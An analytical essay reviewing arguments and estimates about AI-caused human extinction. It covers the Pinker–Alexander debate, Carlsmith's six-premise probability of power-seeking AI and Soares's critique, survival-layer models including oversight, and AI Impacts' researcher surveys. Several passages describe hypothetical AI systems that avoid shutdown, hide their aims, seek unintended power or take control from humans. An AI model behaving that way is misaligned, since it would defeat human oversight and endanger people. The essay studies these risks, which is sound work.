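Other sceptics doubt that anyone will build a machine with such abilities. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker gave his reasons in an open letter to Scott Alexander in September 2026. He complains that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

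In his reply, Alexander argues that "smarter" works like "bigger", with hard cases in the middle and obvious ones at the extremes, such as a cruise ship being bigger than a person. He cites a 2017 spoof paper which argued that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size has many dimensions and every object is big in some and small in others.

He also has statistical evidence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found a similar pattern in rats and primates. Among AI systems, a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering.

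The record of predictions favours Alexander too. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could not work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. In a 2022 debate, Alexander predicted that larger models would solve such problems, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 solved this one easily. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese news report on the letter, Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

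Alexander is right that one machine can be smarter than another in an ordinary sense, and probably smarter than any human. But a factor that explains the differences between existing systems does not show how capable future ones will become. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off and says that nobody has a compelling argument about where. If so, nobody can assume that it will level off far above the human level either.

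Pinker's point about observation is stronger, and correlations between test scores are not evidence against it. A chess program can improve by playing against itself because the rules contain all the information it needs. But reasoning alone can't show whether a new drug damages the liver after two years; someone has to give it to patients and wait. A superintelligence would often have to wait for experimental results too, and its experiments might expose it.

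Humans work under the same limit, yet they have driven many other species to extinction. To show that an AI could not do the same to humans, Pinker would have to show that it could not get the knowledge it needs from existing research or from experiments that nobody notices. His argument makes a sudden takeover less likely, but it does not rule out a takeover altogether, and it is weaker against a system that has decades to learn.

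Pinker also thinks that the best-known doom scenario confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate. In that scenario, which Kasirzadeh traces to a 2003 thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, someone tells a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill humans to stop them switching it off, then turn their bodies into paperclips. The machine needs no drive to dominate, because the scenario relies on instrumental convergence, the idea behind MIRI's argument about resources and shutdown, and on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal.

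Pinker's stronger objection is that the story assumes a system that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences, which developers have no need to build. But the orthogonality thesis is only a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. He can accept it and still think the dangerous combinations will be rare, which is a judgement about probability.

Pinker takes some AI risks seriously, including bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents, and he wants careful safety engineering under independent oversight. Alexander thinks humanity will probably survive, but he puts the chance of extinction at 20% and wants an international agreement to slow AI down.

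### Hattiangadi on unknown operations

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, says in a video clip that predictions of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 are baseless. The predictions depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. She argues that nobody knows exactly what operations a machine would have to perform to build one smarter than us, because anyone who knew would already have built it. She concludes that "we should not be concerned".

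In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Olle Häggström (2026), who works at the same institute, finds this conclusion ambiguous. It could mean that the probability of extinction by AI is insignificant, or that we should ignore the possibility whatever its probability. He rejects both readings because the argument uses no fact about AI except that the technology does not exist yet, so it would apply equally to every future invention. Economists, for example, could no longer forecast growth, which depends mainly on new technology.

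Häggström's other example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Häggström argues that by Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was justified, and Szilard and Albert Einstein had no rational basis for warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in August 1939.

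The 1939 letter is a weaker example than he suggests. Physicists had discovered fission by then, so they knew of a mechanism. Hattiangadi could reply that people who forecast superintelligence know of no comparable mechanism.

But training can produce abilities that nobody specified. Nobody could have written down in advance the calculations a computer would need to beat the world's best Go players, yet training produced a program that beat them. Natural selection likewise produced human intelligence without anyone knowing how. People can therefore produce an ability without first understanding it, so ignorance of the necessary operations is weak evidence that nobody will build the machine.

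Hattiangadi's argument shows only that we do not know whether superintelligence will be built. That is a fair objection to anyone who confidently predicts it by a certain date, but not knowing whether it will exist by 2030 is no reason to conclude that it won't. She also limits her argument to AI that becomes smarter than humans and sets aside harm from accidents and misuse, so it gives no reason to stop worrying about those.

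### LeCun on architectures

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks most of the AI industry is taking the wrong approach. He argues that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text, will never reach human-level intelligence because they lack a proper understanding of the physical world and cannot plan by working out the consequences of their actions.

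If LeCun is right, language models are unlikely to lead to superintelligence, however much companies spend on them. But he believes that other architectures can reach human-level intelligence, and he has founded a company to develop them. His argument therefore bears more on when and how such a machine will arrive than on whether it will. It is also becoming harder to tell which systems the argument covers, since many current models learn from images and from trial and error as well as from text.

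LeCun expects the machines he has in mind to be safe because their builders could write objectives and limits into them directly. Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction from methods like the current ones, so their prediction might not cover such machines. These machines would still have to avoid the problem in the paperclip story, where the machine does exactly what someone told it to do.

Sceptics are often more cautious when asked whether extinction is strictly impossible. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan told Yascha Mounk that he could not categorically rule it out, but would put it "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow". He calls extinction a made-up risk that people have absorbed from films and science fiction, though he accepts that AI is powerful and has argued that something like human-level general intelligence may already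 exist.

That may explain why many people believe in the risk, but it does not make the risk small. Atomic bombs also appeared in a novel before anyone built one. Another weakness of the comparison with aliens is that nobody is spending billions of dollars to bring them here, as companies are to develop AI.

### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

The Stanford political philosopher Rob Reich told WIRED in November 2026 that extinction seemed implausible to him, but that a grave catastrophe was "no longer hypothetical, but imaginable". An imaginable catastrophe that has not happened is still hypothetical, so Reich presumably means that people can now describe in realistic detail how AI could cause one, which moves it from merely conceivable towards feasible. His two views are consistent, because killing a million people is much easier than killing eight billion.

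RAND's own experts divide along similar lines. The Debrief's *Navigating humanity's greatest challenge yet* covers a panel at which two of them, Welburn and Kalra, did not consider AI an irreversible threat at present. Kalra said that "we are an incredibly resilient species". Their colleagues Boudreaux and Alstott did see a threat to humanity's future, and noted that extinction is not the only catastrophe AI could cause. The two pairs may not disagree much about the facts, since a resilient species could still lose its civilisation and be reduced to 800,000 scattered survivors.

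The Existential Risk Observatory thinks that RAND chose the wrong harm to study. It argues that an AI seeking power would not need to kill everyone, because conquerors seldom do. The Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.013% of the country's population. The same share of the world's population today would be roughly a million people. Once in control, the AI could cause extinction by any method and at any speed.

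The general point is sound, but the percentage is misleading. A German army was already fighting inside the Netherlands, and the bombing only completed the country's defeat. In the months that followed, German bombing killed about 40,000 people in Britain, a share of the population several times larger, and Britain did not surrender. An AI would need some equivalent of the army. The Observatory's suggestions that it could manipulate the media or hire people with stolen money are as speculative as the scenarios in RAND's study. The reply admits that this part of its case is speculative.

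Permanent loss of control over AI would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because humanity could never recover its prospects. RAND found that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but that is little evidence of how hard it would be to cause a permanent loss of control.

It is even less informative about the accumulative route, on which AI weakens societies over years until a shock makes them collapse. Suppose that fake videos have destroyed trust in elections, cyberattacks keep closing the banks, and a war then cuts off food imports. Society might collapse without any AI having aimed for that, taken over machinery or learned to survive without humans. None of RAND's four requirements would apply. Kasirzadeh points out that Toby Ord instead pictures an existential catastrophe as a single decisive moment, and that picture leads people to treat disinformation and extinction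 as unrelated.

The accumulative route is easier to believe in because its first steps are already visible, but its later steps, like an AI takeover, have not been observed. Societies also repair damage. Banks improve their security after an attack, and voters may learn to distrust videos. Evidence that the harms are accumulating would have to show damage outpacing repair. Kasirzadeh does not try to say where the critical threshold lies.

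### What a scenario can prove

People who doubt that AI could kill everyone often ask how it would happen. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) answer with a set of stories in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is the mathematician whose safety institute Gowers advises. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, so a disease that killed 99.99% of people would count for them but not for RAND. They sort the stories by who, if anyone, intends to kill.

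| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland and people starve |
| States | Automated drone forces escalate border clashes into a world war |
| Institutions | Robotics companies go to war with governments, and one of them starts a pandemic |
| Individuals | Small groups rehearse an attack on humanity in simulated worlds |
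| AI systems | AI systems seize power, win a war and later use the remaining humans as raw material |

Every omnicide must fall into at least one of these categories, because either somebody intended to kill or nobody did. But we can't infer from a complete classification how likely omnicide is.

The first story matters most for RAND's argument because people die in it without anyone aiming at extinction. If this could happen, RAND's first requirement would not hold for every route to extinction. Critch and Tsimerman show that the story is coherent, but it depends on governments letting farming disappear while their citizens starve, and they do not show that governments would do this.

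A detailed story also tends to seem more probable than it is. Each new detail makes the events easier to picture but adds something that could fail to happen. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%. In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complains of reasoning that adds "one dubious assumption after another". This is a good objection to any single story.

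However, there may be many stories. If twenty independent stories each had a 1% probability, the chance that at least one came true would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. The failure of one story also need not count much against the others. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, humanoid robots become commonplace from 2027. If that happens ten years later, the route may be just as dangerous.

A scenario can show that a harm is conceivable. If someone checks the physics, as RAND did for greenhouse gases, it can also show that the harm is physically possible. To show that someone could bring the harm about, the scenario needs an actor who could get the means and overcome the resistance. RAND's study and the scenarios both rely on judgement about this, and neither gives a probability.

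Vermeer nevertheless firmly rejects shutting AI development down as a precaution, because he thinks this would make sense only if people cared little about AI's benefits. This claim is too strong, since a patient who badly wants an operation may still put it off until the test results come back. If AI were delayed, some people would die of diseases it might have helped to cure, but Vermeer's team did not estimate the probability of extinction and so has no figure to weigh against those deaths.

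His other recommendations are easier to accept. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety. The first three would help whether the attacker was a machine or a human, so a government could adopt them without deciding whether AI could cause human extinction. They would do much less against a gradual loss of control or an economy that no longer needed people.

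## Carlsmith's estimate, which multiplies the probabilities of six premises

RAND's team worked out what an AI would need to kill everyone, but did not estimate the probability. Four years earlier, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk, had tried to estimate the probability of a related catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the danger into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

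Carlsmith estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and permanently take power from nearly all humans. This is broader than the extinction RAND studied, since humans might survive, but narrower than AI catastrophe in general, since it excludes cases where people use AI to do harm.

### The six premises

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

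| Premise | Probability if the premises above it are true | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people will be able to build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
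| Some APS systems in use will seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives his lowest probability, 40%, to two premises, one about the difficulty of alignment and one about a takeover. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need a system that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet, and he thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. The alignment premise also requires that unsafe systems look good enough for someone to release them, which might happen because they hide their aims or because they are very profitable.

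An AI takeover would be far worse than a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to serve as warnings, which might lead to recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans. Nuclear accidents had a similar effect on nuclear power in the United States. But he also thinks a world that had already let so much damage happen would be in serious trouble.

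Carlsmith regards 5% as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to do so. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty, Carlsmith's 5% allows for the chance that nobody builds the dangerous systems. If someone is sure that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, she can replace Carlsmith's 65% for that premise with 100%, which raises his total to 7.9%. If she is also sure that people will have incentives to build them, the total rises to 9.9%. Most of the disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore about what would happen once people could build such systems and wanted to.

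### How far the total moves

Carlsmith did not give new probabilities for the premises when he raised his estimate to more than 10%. In his replies to one reviewer, he wrote that he was thinking of revising his probability for the takeover premise, because most worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may be ones in which it takes over. Doubling that probability from 40% to 80% would bring the total to 10.3%, but the published figures don't show whether he did this.

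Small changes to all six probabilities have an even larger effect. The overall probability becomes 13.5% if each rises by a fifth, with a ceiling of 100%, and 1.3% if each falls by a fifth. Two people could therefore be within a fifth of Carlsmith's probability on every premise and reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises and got overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%. He adds that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. He offers the numbers mainly to help people locate their disagreements, and because a phrase such as "significant risk" would be even less informative.

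Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews of the report, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects the twelve whose writers agreed to publish them. The reviewers include the philosophers David Wallace and Christian Tarsney, the AI researcher Neel Nanda, Nate Soares of MIRI and an anonymous computer scientist. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares put the risk at 77% using a three-premise version of the argument, and at about 69% using all six premises.

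| Premise | Carlsmith | Carlsmith, each raised by a fifth | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 78% | 85% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 96% | 100% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 48% | 90% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 78% | 95% |
| Takeover | 40% | 48% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **13.5%** | **69%** |

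Carlsmith and Soares differ most on the premises about alignment and takeover. If Carlsmith used Soares's figures for those two premises and kept his own for the rest, his overall estimate would be 27%.

They disagree about warnings before a takeover. Soares thinks few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so a warning on that scale will probably never come. If it did, he expects people to waste it. He points out that Covid-19 cost about $10 trillion and predicts that governments still won't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

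Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling, but he points out that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were much smaller disasters and did change policy. He imagines an AI that crashes the financial system and kills fifty million people before anyone can stop it, and thinks countries would then threaten to bomb each other's data centres to prevent a repeat. Soares accepts that such an event might change minds, but thinks an AI is very unlikely to do that much damage and no more. They therefore disagree partly about how quickly AI abilities will grow, and evidence about that could change either man's mind.

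### The multi-stage fallacy

Soares also objects to the method, arguing that someone who wants to appear reasonably uncertain will give each step of an argument a probability of around 50%. Six such probabilities multiply to about 1.6%, and three multiply to 12.5%, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares suspects that it comes mostly from the multi-step format.

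People call this mistake the multi-stage fallacy. In the usual example, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and arrived at a very low probability, but Trump won.

Carlsmith replies that some claims do need many things to happen. For example, multiplying probabilities is the right way to assess a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. An estimate should use as many steps as the claim contains. He thinks the case for an AI catastrophe contains at least three, because AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to deal with it.

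Carlsmith also ran the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%, almost the same as before. This is weak evidence that the format made no difference, since he was trying to keep his answers consistent. Soares's figures are more informative because he chose them quickly. His estimate fell by eight percentage points when he went from three steps to six, even though he was trying to avoid this effect. The drop would probably be larger for someone with less extreme views. But eight points is much smaller than the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%, so most of that gap must come from what the two men believe about AI.

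Soares thinks the best remedy is to split survival into conditions in the same way. Suppose humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. Someone might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival and leave a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive even if some of these conditions fail. He is right, but his own estimate has the same weakness, since a catastrophe might happen even if some of his six premises are false.

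### Premises that are linked

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming that any earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities is correct even though the premises are connected. It would be a mistake if each had been estimated alone. The remaining danger is that people don't adjust their estimates enough when they imagine the earlier premises coming true.

A made-up example shows how large the adjustment can be. Suppose there is an even chance that governments and companies will handle AI competently. If they are incompetent, there is a 90% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster and a 90% chance that such a disaster would lead to a takeover. If they are competent, each chance is 10%. To someone who doesn't know how competent they are, each step seems to have a probability of 50%, and multiplying the two would give 25%.

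But a disaster would raise the probability of incompetence from 50% to 90%. The chance of a takeover after a disaster is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and the correct probability of a disaster followed by a takeover is 0.5 × 0.82, or 41%.

Soares believes Carlsmith's later probabilities should be much higher, because if the future has already followed the first few steps of a story, whoever told the story probably understood something important. Carlsmith agrees with the principle but doubts that it applies so widely. For instance, how hard alignment is seems to have little to do with how soon AI arrives or how well governments respond.

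### Ranges instead of single values

Even a careful conditional estimate doesn't show how unsure its author is. Bates tried to show this uncertainty with a simulation in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry for an essay contest run by the charitable Future Fund. Bates used questions modelled on Carlsmith's premises to survey 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. The questions set no date by which the events had to happen and concerned only out-of-control AI.

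A computer then picked one person's answer to each question at random and multiplied the answers together. It did this 5,000 times. Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no sign of aliens.

Without allowance for uncertainty, the survey implied a risk of 18.7%. In the simulation, about half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. Low results are common because a single low probability makes the whole product low. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and a sixth step cannot raise that because its probability is at most 100%.

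Bates's headline estimate of 1.6% is a geometric mean of the results, which gives much more weight to very low values than an ordinary average does. For example, if the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%, the chance of a catastrophe is about 20%, the ordinary average, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 2.5%. The ordinary average is the one to use when deciding how much to spend on protection.

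In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader asked what meaning of probability could justify taking a geometric mean over possible worlds. Another defended it as a good default, with several exceptions, for combining the forecasts of equally reliable people. Combining forecasts is a different task from averaging over the worlds one person might live in. Bates accepts that the ordinary average stays close to the usual estimates, so the simulation gives no good reason to act as if the risk were 1.6%.

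Drawing the answer to each premise separately also ignores the correlation between a person's answers. If a pessimist gives 90% to both steps of an argument and an optimist gives 10% to both, their overall probabilities are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Drawing each step's answer at random from the two people lowers the average to 25%.

The simulation is more useful for showing disagreement. Bates also ran it on the figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, after raising their odds by half and assuming that human-level AI arrives. The overall risk then matched the Future Fund's 15%, but between 35% and 40% of the results were below 3%. Bates concludes that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low.

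According to Bates's analysis, the most informative question is whether humans could stop a misbehaving AI that already had some resources. The non-experts in the survey gave roughly even odds, whereas the experts gave a three in four chance that humans would fail. Carlsmith and Soares differ most on this question.

### Multiplying the ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start with how humanity might survive. They describe four possibilities:

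- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

They treat the four as layers of protection in a Swiss cheese model, where one working layer is enough to save humanity. The probability of destruction is the product of each layer's probability of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. In a simple version of the calculation, every layer has the same chance of working.

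| Chance that each layer works | Probability of destruction |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65.6% |
| 25% | 31.6% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 75% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 0.01% |

Someone who rated all the layers equally would have to give each at least a 68% chance of working to bring the risk below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues think that anyone who dismisses the risk must be unreasonably confident in the layers. A ban needs the whole world to agree even though each country would gain by breaking it, and oversight of ever more powerful systems must become ever more reliable. But 68% is not obviously unreasonable for every layer, and someone who is nearly sure of one layer can doubt the rest.

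The 6.25% in the table is close to Carlsmith's 5% only by coincidence. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. They count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, but not AI systems merely holding political control, which might qualify under Carlsmith's premises.

The way someone divides up the problem can also change the estimate she reaches from total ignorance. If she assigns 50% to every step, Carlsmith's six premises yield a risk of 1.6% and the four layers yield 6.25%. Soares's division, in which humanity needs three things to survive, yields 87.5%. People therefore can't get a reliable number from ignorance alone, and need evidence both about the steps and about whether the division is right.

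Vredenburgh (2025) observes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that people usually debate AI risk by assuming that humanity will survive and asking what could go wrong. If they instead start by assuming destruction, doubters have to explain what would save us. It is fair to ask doubters for reasons, but changing the starting assumption is not evidence that the risk is high.

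Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, questions whether oversight should be given a 50% chance of working. People will probably rely on AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing systems are aligned. If half of the possible oversight methods depend on alignment in this way, oversight has only a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed. This raises the total risk from 6.25% to 9.4%. Adjusting for methods that depend on a ban raises it further, to 10.4%.

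Unknown ways of surviving would instead lower the estimate. Adding a fifth layer to cover them, again with a 50% chance of working, would halve the risk to about 3.1%. If that layer contained four separate possibilities at 50% each, the risk would fall to 0.4%. Grossi concludes that nobody has a sensible basis for choosing any particular figure. This is the multi-stage fallacy again, since anyone can lower the total by adding layers.

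The philosopher Leonard Dung makes a related criticism, that the method gives only an upper bound on the risk because it leaves out some ways of surviving, such as aligned AI systems restraining misaligned ones. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their list of ways to survive to a list of reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, where a few reasons cover most cases and it would be odd if the real one were missing. The comparison is weak because we know from experience why people miss parties, and nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI.

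The appropriate policy depends on the layer people are relying on. People hoping for a ban should be ready to push for one after a serious accident, while those hoping for alignment should create conditions in which AI systems are content to coexist with humans. These policies can interfere with each other. Grossi imagines a ban that slows research for years and then fails, leaving people with outdated methods for controlling the powerful AI that someone eventually builds. Multiplying four probabilities accounts for this effect only if the person choosing them has already allowed for it.

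### From measured capabilities to estimated harm

Nuclear engineers have been dividing disasters into steps since the 1970s. The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, used fault trees, diagrams that trace a disaster back to the failures that could cause it. Engineers multiply the probabilities of failures that must occur together, and combine them as alternatives where any one failure is enough. Carlsmith's argument is a single branch in which all six premises must hold, so their probabilities are multiplied. If an independent route to catastrophe carried a 3% risk, the total including Carlsmith's 5% would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 7.9%.

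Several research groups are now adapting such methods to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It focuses on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some forms of loss of control. In the paper, a risk model traces the paths from a hazard to a harm, then estimates how likely and how severe each one is.

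If criminals attempt 100 attacks on hospitals each year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If tests show that a new AI system would raise the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to $15 million, and the extra $5 million is due to the system. People can measure these numbers, or at least compare them with records, unlike the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises.

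Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals for doing this. One estimates the risk of particular scenarios. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a conditional probability at each link, to help set limits on acceptable risk. A network handles linked premises better than a single chain does because it can include a common cause, such as the competence of governments in the earlier example. Its users can also revise the probabilities when test results or incidents come in. But large networks are hard to compute, and experts struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities for so many links.

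The nuclear models also worked because engineers could list most of the ways a reactor can fail. No comparable list exists for general-purpose AI systems, which operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Existing models of cyber risk are based on human attackers whose abilities change slowly. Researchers have described catastrophic scenarios in increasing detail but have few methods for assigning them probabilities.

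Jackson and colleagues describe one framework that reports risk in bands, with written assumptions, rather than as exact probabilities. They also call for independent evaluation, disclosure with different levels of detail for different readers, and institutions that keep the models up to date. One of their open questions is how to check whether a model is right.

The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act already requires companies that sign it to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. It does not define those methods, and researchers have not agreed on what they are.

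## What surveys of AI researchers have found

Carlsmith's 5% is one person's estimate, and Soares, another careful reader, estimated 77%. Surveys collect such estimates from many people. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, led all four surveys.

### The 2023 survey

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues. It received 2,778 responses, a response rate of about 15%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders.

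Nearly everyone answered two kinds of question that mentioned extinction. One concerned machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. AI Impacts wrote three versions of this question and gave each respondent one at random. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported these answers:

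| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. For the question that produced the 38% figure, respondents considered five possible effects of high-level machine intelligence, assuming that it will exist.

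Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* observed that the headlines of January 2024 all reported that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. AI Impacts accepts that nobody knows how much of the 5% was for literal extinction, but it has some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

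### Why the mean is three times the median

Suppose nine researchers answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is 16.4%, and about three quarters of it comes from the two highest answers. If the highest answer were 100% instead of 70%, the mean would rise to 19.8% but the median would still be 5%.

The real answers have a similar shape. The psychologist Julian Kauk compared them with the answers of AI models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). He found that the middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%, which is too wide for any single number to represent what researchers think.

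The median describes a typical researcher's answer better than the mean does, because a few extreme or careless answers hardly affect it. The mean is more useful for deciding how much to spend on protection, as it was with Bates's simulated results. Reports sometimes confuse the two. IFLScience, for example, called the 5% median the "mean prediction", when the mean was more than three times as high.

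### The fourth survey

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024, so it reflects opinion from well before the events of 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

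When asked about "future AI advances" in general, researchers gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for human extinction or similar disempowerment. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the probability at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

The median doubled in a year, but this is weak evidence that researchers became much more worried. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, and a median can double when very few people change their minds. If the middle researcher of the nine moves from 5% to 10%, the median doubles while the mean goes from 16.4% to 17%. People like round numbers, so the median tends to jump from one popular answer to the next. If 51% of answers are at 10% or above, the median is only just 10%. The margin of error on that share is about 2.5 points, so another sample of the same size could easily have produced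 a lower median.

Researchers' expectations about timing changed much more than their risk estimates. In 2016, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the fourth survey. Between the 2022 survey and the fourth, the expected date moved 17 years earlier, while the mean risk on the general wording rose from 15.7% to 18.3%. Most researchers apparently do not think that an earlier arrival makes a catastrophe much more likely, although it would leave less time to prepare.

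### How wording changes the answers

In the 2023 results, the median probability of extinction from losing control of AI was 10%, while the median for extinction from AI advances in general was 5%. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. AI Impacts assigned the versions of the question at random, so the most likely explanation is the wording. Naming a specific mechanism may make the outcome seem more probable, as details do in a story.

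The forecasts of dates have a larger inconsistency. In the fourth survey, the date for even odds was 2042 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for machines that could automate every occupation. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not fully understand it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), adds that a change of framing can shift the expected date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition is held constant.

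Some critics suspect that people who answer "5%" often mean a far smaller number. In one 2023 forecasting study, people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were almost a million times lower than those given under the usual wording. AI Impacts replies that nobody has repeated this result, and that someone rounding a tiny probability to a whole percentage would write 0% or 1%. It also found that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers.

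That is a good answer to the worry about rounding, but a weaker one to the worry that many respondents have no number in mind and choose one that looks small. These respondents may use 5% to mean "unlikely, but don't ignore it", and might express the same attitude as one in ten thousand if the answer box were different.

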